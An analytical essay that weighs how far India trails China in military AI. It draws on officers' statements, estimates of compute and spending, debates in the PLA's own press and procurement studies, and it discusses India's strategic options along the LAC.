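"We are also not behind," Rana said of military AI in NDTV's *AI Already Reshaping India's Wars*, and he recommended fielding small systems at ground level without waiting for large ones. General Anil Chauhan, then CDS, sounded less sure the following month. He said that AI helps commanders make timely and correct decisions, India TV (2026) reported, but also that India was taking "baby steps in AI" and had "yet to formulate how we want to use it", according to the defence news site Brahmand. Rana's story is believable as an account of one useful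 tool, but it is weak evidence of how India compares with China.

### Operation Sindoor and Chinese satellites

In May 2025 India struck targets in Pakistan after a terrorist attack at Pahalgam in Kashmir. The fighting, which India calls Operation Sindoor, raised the possibility that Chinese surveillance could be used against India without the PLA moving any troops.

Indian officers disagreed in public about how much China had helped Pakistan. Chauhan said in Singapore a few weeks later that India had seen no unusual activity on its northern border, and that Pakistan could have bought satellite images commercially, from China or elsewhere. In July Lieutenant General Rahul R. Singh, a deputy chief of the army, said that Pakistan had been getting "live inputs" from China. As evidence, he described talks between the Indian and Pakistani armies in which the Pakistani side knew that a particular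 Indian weapon was primed and asked India to pull it back. That shows Pakistan had good information, but it doesn't identify the source, and Singh did not say how India had traced it to China. He also did not mention AI, which is not needed to pass on satellite images.

By late 2026 India's senior officer was treating the link as a planning assumption. On 27 November Subramani said that whatever China had in ISR (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance), positioning, navigation and timing "will be available to the Pakistanis", according to The New Indian Express' *Pakistan's space capabilities, boosted by China and Turkey* (2026). He expected Turkey to help Pakistan too. Positioning matters because a missile guided by China's BeiDou satellites does not depend on the American GPS. Subramani was talking about the future, so his statement does not show what China supplied in 2025.

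The Indian Army also used its own software in the operation. Joshi cites Lieutenant General Rajiv Sahni, who ran the Army's information systems at the time, as saying that AI tools had improved surveillance, intelligence and precision targeting. The tools included a program for collating electronic intelligence and one called Trinetra, which gives commanders a single picture of the battlefield. Joshi considers the operation a "significant validation" of the Army's plans. But it lasted only a few days and was fought against Pakistan. The PLA has more satellites and could jam Indian networks over a longer campaign.

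### The 2026 face-offs in Arunachal

Relations on the LAC seemed to be improving. In October 2024 India and China reached an understanding to end their standoff in eastern Ladakh. In November 2025 the army chief, General Upendra Dwivedi, said there had been "a lot of improvement" since the understanding, according to a DRDO press digest (2025). Xi Jinping visited India in September 2026. That month Subramani called the border stable and said there was no cause for concern.

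On 22 October Shatrujeet Singh Kapur, head of the Indo-Tibetan Border Police (ITBP), told his men that face-offs with Chinese troops were continuing at several places in Arunachal. *ITBP Chief Confirms Ongoing China Face-Offs In Arunachal* (MK, 2026) describes this as the force's first public acknowledgement of face-offs that had been escalating since July. Jairam Ramesh of the opposition Congress party said that corps commanders had held talks in September after a face-off at Taksing, and alleged that India had lost access to patrolling points.

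The government played the matter down. Unnamed sources in IANS's *'No specific incident'* (2026) described Kapur's remarks as a comment on routine preparedness, although he had spoken of face-offs in "the past few days". The foreign ministry was a little more direct. Its spokesman said that trouble arises when Chinese forces depart from their usual patrolling patterns, but gave no details of the current cases (Jacob, *India says Chinese deviation from established patrolling patterns disturbs LAC situation*, 2026).

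Sanjay Kulkarni, a retired lieutenant general who commanded a brigade and a division in Arunachal, told the journalist Javaria Rana (2026), in *‘Face-offs with PLA not new, but we must be alert’*, that he had dealt with similar face-offs at Taksing and elsewhere from the 1980s to the 2000s. He said that when Chinese troops refuse to leave, Indian troops pitch their tents opposite them. The Chinese may have rations for seven to ten days. The two sides talk without firing, and both go home when winter sets in.

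No source links the 2026 face-offs to AI. Kapur, the foreign ministry and Kulkarni all discussed them without mentioning it. The face-offs also fit poorly with Nanda's idea, published a month before they began to escalate, that the PLA could keep up pressure with fewer visible troops. A commander can use surveillance to see that a spot is empty, but he still has to put soldiers there to hold it against an Indian patrol. Better sensors might have helped the PLA choose when to act, but nobody has offered evidence that they did.

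The next round of talks lasted nearly ten days. Lieutenant General Girish Kalia met his Chinese counterpart, with an Indian diplomat present, to ease tensions before winter, according to Outlook India's *India, China Hold 10-Day Military Talks To Ease Tensions Along Arunachal Border* (2026).

The ITBP was meanwhile preparing for both drone warfare and another clash like Galwan. Kapur said that every border battalion now had a drone platoon, and that the force planned to spend 70% of a 4-billion-rupee grant on drone warfare. The home ministry had also approved in principle a modernization plan ten times the size of that grant, with a quarter of it for drones and defences against them. The entire force of about 95,000 is due to take a new course called "Strike" by the end of 2027 to prepare for another Galwan. Kapur is having underground shelters dug at forward posts because anything above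 ground could become a target.

Kapur's reasons are more hopeful than Sawhney's. In Jagran's *चीन सीमा पर आईटीबीपी की बड़ी तैयारी* (2026), he cites Ukraine to argue that drones let a small country give a large one a hard fight. India is the weaker side on the LAC, so cheap drones could narrow China's advantage as well as add to it. Kapur does not say how many drones a platoon has, how high they can fly or whether they use any AI.

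### What the CDS said about AI

In mid-November, Subramani named AI-driven competition as one of three shifts in modern warfare, along with the rising cost of missile defence and battlefields that extend across whole countries, according to Outlook India's *Modern Warfare Explained* (2026). On 27 November he said that armed forces that master AI and adopt it quickly "will have a decisive advantage in future conflicts", as quoted in IANS's *CDS General Raja Subramani unveils India's blueprint for future warfare* (2026). He also said that technology had sharply shortened the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting, the kill chain that Chinese strategists hope to speed up.

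At the same event, he named China when asked about Pakistan's satellites, but his reported remarks on AI did not mention China. He did not estimate how much AI the PLA uses on the LAC or say whether he expects China's military to have the decisive advantage. He had reasons to be discreet, since the talks in Arunachal had ended only days before and any public estimate would have revealed to Beijing how much India can see.

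## How large the gap is, and whether it is overstated

There is no official number for China's lead in AI, so Indian writers in 2025 and 2026 mostly judged it by counting computer chips, comparing budgets and asking how well the armed services share data. The chip counts and budgets suggest a very large Chinese lead. Data sharing probably matters more, but nobody has measured how well the PLA does it.

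### Computing

Modern AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. In February 2026 Joshi said India had around 38,000 GPUs, with another 20,000 expected soon, compared with hundreds of thousands in China and millions in the United States. He warned that a chip count measures capacity and speed rather than quality, since smaller models can often perform as well as larger ones and much depends on data, memory and software.

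Neither figure is specific to the military. China's covers the whole country, and the PLA's share is unknown. India's 38,000 is a common pool that, according to the government's Digital India site, start-ups and academics can use at an affordable rate. It excludes chips that companies or the armed forces own.

Joshi's figure for China is also too low. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026) estimates that China has access to computing power equal to about 2.8 million of Nvidia's powerful H100 chips, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The total includes legal imports, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and chips that Chinese firms use remotely in other countries. The chips abroad account for about a million and are the least certain part. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggled chips at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's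 total. That implies about 2 million inside the country, close to ChinaTalk's domestic figure of 1.8 million. The two estimates share some data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

If every chip in India's pool were as good as an H100, China would have about 50 times as much computing power at home as India, and nearly 75 times as much including the chips abroad. Joshi's "hundreds of thousands" would have suggested a gap of between 5 and 25 times.

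How much this gap matters to a brigade in Ladakh depends on the task. Training a large language model from scratch can take thousands of GPUs for weeks, and China has an overwhelming advantage there. Watching a border takes far fewer GPUs. If one GPU can run recognition software on 30 video feeds, 100 GPUs can cover 3,000 cameras. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) gives an average price of nearly 115 rupees per GPU-hour in the government scheme, so running 100 GPUs for a year would cost about 100 million rupees, or a little over $1 million. The Army could not put secret images on a shared commercial service, and its own secure machines would cost more, but the total would still be small for a defence ministry.

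India isn't fully using the chips it has, and for now a lack of projects seems to be a bigger constraint than a lack of chips. In October 2026 a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government was likely to encourage the companies supplying them to sell capacity abroad, even as it planned to add another 10,000 GPUs.

### Money

Nanda cites SIPRI's estimates that China spent about $336 billion on its military in 2025 and India $92.1 billion, a ratio of about 3.6 to 1. PRS, an Indian legislative research organization, gives the same ratio for 2024. The 2025 ratio falls to about 2.7 to 1 if one uses China's official budget instead of SIPRI's estimate. That budget was $245.2 billion, according to The Star's *The AI race* (2026).

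Total budgets are a poor guide to a war over a Himalayan valley. China is paying for a navy to face America's, and most of that navy would be useless in Tibet. India also has to guard its border with Pakistan. On the other hand, annual budgets leave out what China bought in earlier years, including the roads and airfields it has built on the plateau.

Spending on AI itself would be a better measure, but no one knows the figure. Nanda notes that India's Department of Defence Production earlier set aside 1 billion rupees a year for military AI projects, and compares this with a defence budget of 7.85 trillion rupees for 2026–27, which is 7,850 times as large. The comparison makes India look more negligent than it is, because the earmark is older than the budget and covers only one department's projects. India can also fund AI work from the 291 billion rupees it allots to defence research, or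 acquire AI in the weapons it buys.

Other estimates are much higher. According to Fox News, the Delhi Policy Group, an Indian think tank, said in 2023 that India spent around $50 million a year on AI and China spent more than 30 times as much. A study published by DRAS, an Indian defence research group, puts India's 2023 spending at $700 million.

The best public figure for China's spending on military AI is a minimum. In 2021 CSET reported that about 1.9% of the public contracts the PLA awarded between April and November 2020 involved AI or autonomy, and it estimated that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on such systems. That minimum is 32 times the Delhi Policy Group's $50 million figure for India, which may be how the group arrived at "more than 30 times."

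| Estimate of India's yearly spending | Amount | China's $1.6 billion minimum as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Earmark cited by Nanda | About $11 million | More than 100 |
| Delhi Policy Group | About $50 million | 32 |
| DRAS | $700 million | 2.3 |

The DRAS figure is hard to believe unless it includes ordinary drones and software, because it would equal about a fifth of India's current defence research budget. The Chinese figure is six years old and was a minimum estimate even then. Any ratio of Chinese to Indian spending on military AI is therefore a guess.

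### Unshared data

At the summit where Rana told his story about Yangtse, the Army displayed its AI tools, but Joshi saw little of the Air Force's or the Navy's. The Air Force does have some, including programs that identify enemy aircraft and predict where they are going. Joshi complains that the three services have not integrated their data, so no AI model can compare what one service sees with what the others see.

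When each service keeps its data to itself, analysts can badly underestimate a threat. Suppose there is a 1% chance in any given week that the PLA is preparing a move in a particular valley. An Army ground sensor detects extra trucks, an Air Force radar detects extra flights, and a Navy patrol aircraft on loan to the border photographs new tents. Each sign is ten times as likely if a move is coming as if it isn't. An analyst who sees only one of them should put the chance of a move at about 9%, and will probably wait. An analyst who sees all three should put it at about 91%. An ordinary exercise could produce all three signs at once, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 9%. Extra GPUs cannot make up this difference unless the services share their data.

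DRAS calls the problem a "capability-integration gap" and attributes it more to organization than to talent or technology. It rates India's integration as partial and China's as high. However, it bases the Chinese rating on the PLA's doctrine, which describes what the PLA wants to do. The study describes its scores as estimates from open sources.

As a remedy, India plans to put units from all three services under joint theatre commands. The Hoover Institution (2026) describes progress on Indian defence reform as slow. Chanakya Forum expected the PLA to use AI to attack the links between the services while the new commands were still inexperienced. Joshi also cites technology adviser Subimal Bhattacharji's complaint about "institutional inertia", and lists procurement bureaucracy, rivalry between the services and a culture that avoids risk.

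### The Indian skeptics

Several Indian analysts doubt that the PLA has solved these problems either. *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?*, a January 2026 paper from the Takshashila Institution, a Bengaluru think tank, argues that PLA writers often treat AI as a shortcut around their army's lack of combat experience. Software trained on the PLA's own exercises seems unlikely to make up for that lack. The paper also argues that the PLA expects more of AI than it has demonstrated, and that its enthusiasm may hide weaknesses in training, joint operations and campaign design.

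The Takshashila Institution does not dismiss the PLA, though. It describes university researchers who use DeepSeek's language models to turn raw intelligence into warnings for commanders. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, lets anyone download its models, so India could build on them too if it trusted them.

Nanda also expects cyber vulnerability and a lack of battlefield validation to hold the PLA back. He calls Chinese military AI "not a magic weapon" but "a serious strategic accelerator". He writes that China has not overtaken the United States in military AI, and that it is too simple to say the law makes every Chinese AI firm share its work with the PLA.

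Other skeptics point to hardware. ORF's *Schrödinger's Army* (2026), by Harsh V. Pant and Atul Kumar, reports recurring problems with quality control, maintenance and systems integration. Chinese radars such as the JY-27 earned a poor reputation during Operation Sindoor and the American operation in Venezuela in January 2026, and the PLA relies on the same systems across the LAC. Pant and Kumar also ask whether corruption, the official reason for Xi's purges, let bad weapons through testing. These doubts about air defence are fair, but the failure of radars operated by other countries is weak evidence about Chinese software. The Hoover Institution warns that Sindoor should make India concerned about the PLA rather than give it "undue confidence".

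Oneindia's *China's Paper Dragon* makes a more popular version of the argument, contrasting the PLA's parades with India's constant deployments in Kashmir and elsewhere. Fighting insurgents hardens soldiers but gives them little practice against jamming, satellites or massed missiles.

Most of these skeptics are civilians. Among serving officers, Rana came closest to their view when he said that India was "also not behind".

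### Doubts in the PLA's own press

For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Koichiro Takagi, a Japanese colonel, read all the military theory articles that the PLA Daily published in 2023. Of about 370 articles, 132 discussed intelligentization. Forty dealt with decision-making and only ten with battlefield awareness, although that would help most in a standoff on the LAC. Some writers, though, recommended unmanned systems for watching China's long borders.

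The same newspaper printed many objections. Machine learning usually needs labelled examples, but intercepted signals and reconnaissance images arrive without labels. Camouflage and deception mix false data with true. One author thought only quantum computers could learn fast enough to keep up with a battle. Some of the complaints about ChatGPT are out of date, because language models have improved enormously since 2023, but false data planted by an enemy is still a problem.

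Takagi concludes that the PLA knows it may be overestimating AI and is betting on it anyway. One argument for the bet in PLA Daily was that London's horse manure problem seemed insoluble until cars replaced horses. Takagi's conclusion weakens Takshashila's case a little, since officers who debate a technology's flaws in print are less likely to believe exaggerated claims about it.

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research institute RAND, reviews more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers. It finds that the PLA wants above all to integrate AI across its kill chains, and that many of its decision-makers are starting to see how hard this will be.

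In August 2026, the state news agency Xinhua was still listing poor integration of intelligent systems, badly adapted algorithms and weak combat effectiveness among the PLA's faults, according to *China's PLA Is Entering A Dangerous New Phase* (Saxena, 2026). Xinhua has little reason to make the PLA look weak to foreigners. But Xi had just purged Zhang Youxia, one of the PLA's most senior generals, so it was convenient to report failings that could be blamed on the old leadership.

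### What the PLA has tried to buy

Procurement records are a better test than essays. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, about 12 a day. They identified the requests with keyword searches and language models, and translated them with a language model. They then read a large subset by hand, checking the original Chinese of requests about command, surveillance and targeting.

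The PLA was asking for AI in every domain of war. It wanted software to merge data from many sensors, suggest targets and recognize people by how they walk. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The requests focused most on American advantages, particularly at sea and in space. Most budgets were small, many deadlines were only three to six months away, and none of the requests was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign of wide experimentation and quick prototyping.

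The study supports the Takshashila argument on one point, suggesting that the PLA wants decision-support software partly because it distrusts its officers' judgement. But it also shows that intelligentization is more than a slogan, since units were trying to spend money on it every day.

Probasco and colleagues could not tell which requests led to tools that the PLA adopted, or how well any of them worked. Their broad definition of "AI-related" includes virtual reality and data management, while their count omits classified purchases. Even so, if one request in twenty produced a working tool, the PLA would have gained 450 in two years. Joshi reports that India's defence minister launched 75 AI products in 2022, but a product's launch does not mean soldiers are using it either.

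Even if the skeptics are right that the PLA falls short of its own aims, it can still be far ahead of India. The PLA measures itself against the United States, and by that standard it is short of chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that since 2022 about 10% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in China and 72% in America. But that 10% is dozens of times India's public pool. ORF makes a similar case for the rest of the PLA, questioning its radars but pointing to better roads, networked brigades and a plan to seize the initiative within 24 to 48 hours.

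The reply is convincing on chips, money and missiles, but much less so on integration. If Chinese sensors and headquarters cannot share data well, the PLA has the same problem as India, and its extra chips will not help much until it solves that problem.

### Who gains from each estimate

A service that wants drones or a data centre benefits if China's lead looks large, and so do the start-ups that hope to sell to it. Opposition politicians can present a large lead as proof of neglect, much as Rahul Gandhi did with Ladakh. Ministers and generals who answer for the border would rather the lead looked small. FORCE's 2024 *The War Has Changed* complains that India's military leaders regularly assure the nation they are ready to fight China and Pakistan together. An officer may need to stress the lead in budget requests and play it down in public.

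FORCE has a stake too, since its editor, Sawhney, had forecast that India would be defeated within ten days. The article takes an American request for talks with the PLA as a sign that the US military was unsure it could win. But rival armies also talk to avoid accidents, as the Americans and Soviets did during the Cold War.

Beijing gains if Indians think resistance is hopeless, which is a good reason to discount its parades and robot videos. American researchers also have policies to promote. Probasco and colleagues, for example, use their findings to argue against loosening controls on chip exports to China. An awkward admission, such as General Chauhan's remark about "baby steps", therefore deserves more weight than a confident claim, though these motives don't make an estimate wrong.

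### Match, select or wait

Hardly anyone in India proposes to match China in every area. DRAS comes closest, with a ten-year plan that ends in autonomous platforms and a fully networked force, but it too accepts that India cannot match its rivals' spending. To equal SIPRI's figure for China's military spending, India would have to spend another $244 billion a year, which is more than two and a half times what it spends now.

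Joshi calls competing in every field "unrealistic" and wants India to choose asymmetric capabilities, which exploit an opponent's weaknesses without copying its strengths. Nanda suggests surveillance, cyber defence, electronic warfare, undersea awareness, logistics and decision support. Decoys and false radio traffic could be a cheap addition, because PLA authors in the articles Takagi read worry about software that cannot tell true data from false.

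Choosing what to leave out is hard. Nanda also wants India to have its own secure cloud, trusted chips, military datasets, AI models and test ranges, and a list that long is no longer very selective. Sharing data among the services should come first, because it would make every sensor India already owns more useful and the main obstacles are domestic.

Diplomacy could give India more time, as Panag hoped when he judged it a decade or more behind China. ORF notes that more than 50,000 troops from each side have stayed near the LAC since 2020, and proposes basing each army's withdrawal on how long it would take to return instead of on distance. If a Chinese brigade can return from 200 kilometres away in one day and an Indian brigade needs three, an equal pullback means the Indian brigade arrives two days after the Chinese one. The PLA would have to move much farther back to make the arrangement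 fair, and the two governments have so far not agreed to anything like it.

Lalwani (2026) told a US congressional commission that talk of a rapprochement between India and China was overstated because their interests conflict too deeply. He wanted Congress to strengthen India's defences. Delay helps India only if it improves faster than China. Saxena thinks the purges have given India a chance to do that while Xi rebuilds the high command, but expects Xi to present the new leadership by the Party congress of October 2027, less than a year away.
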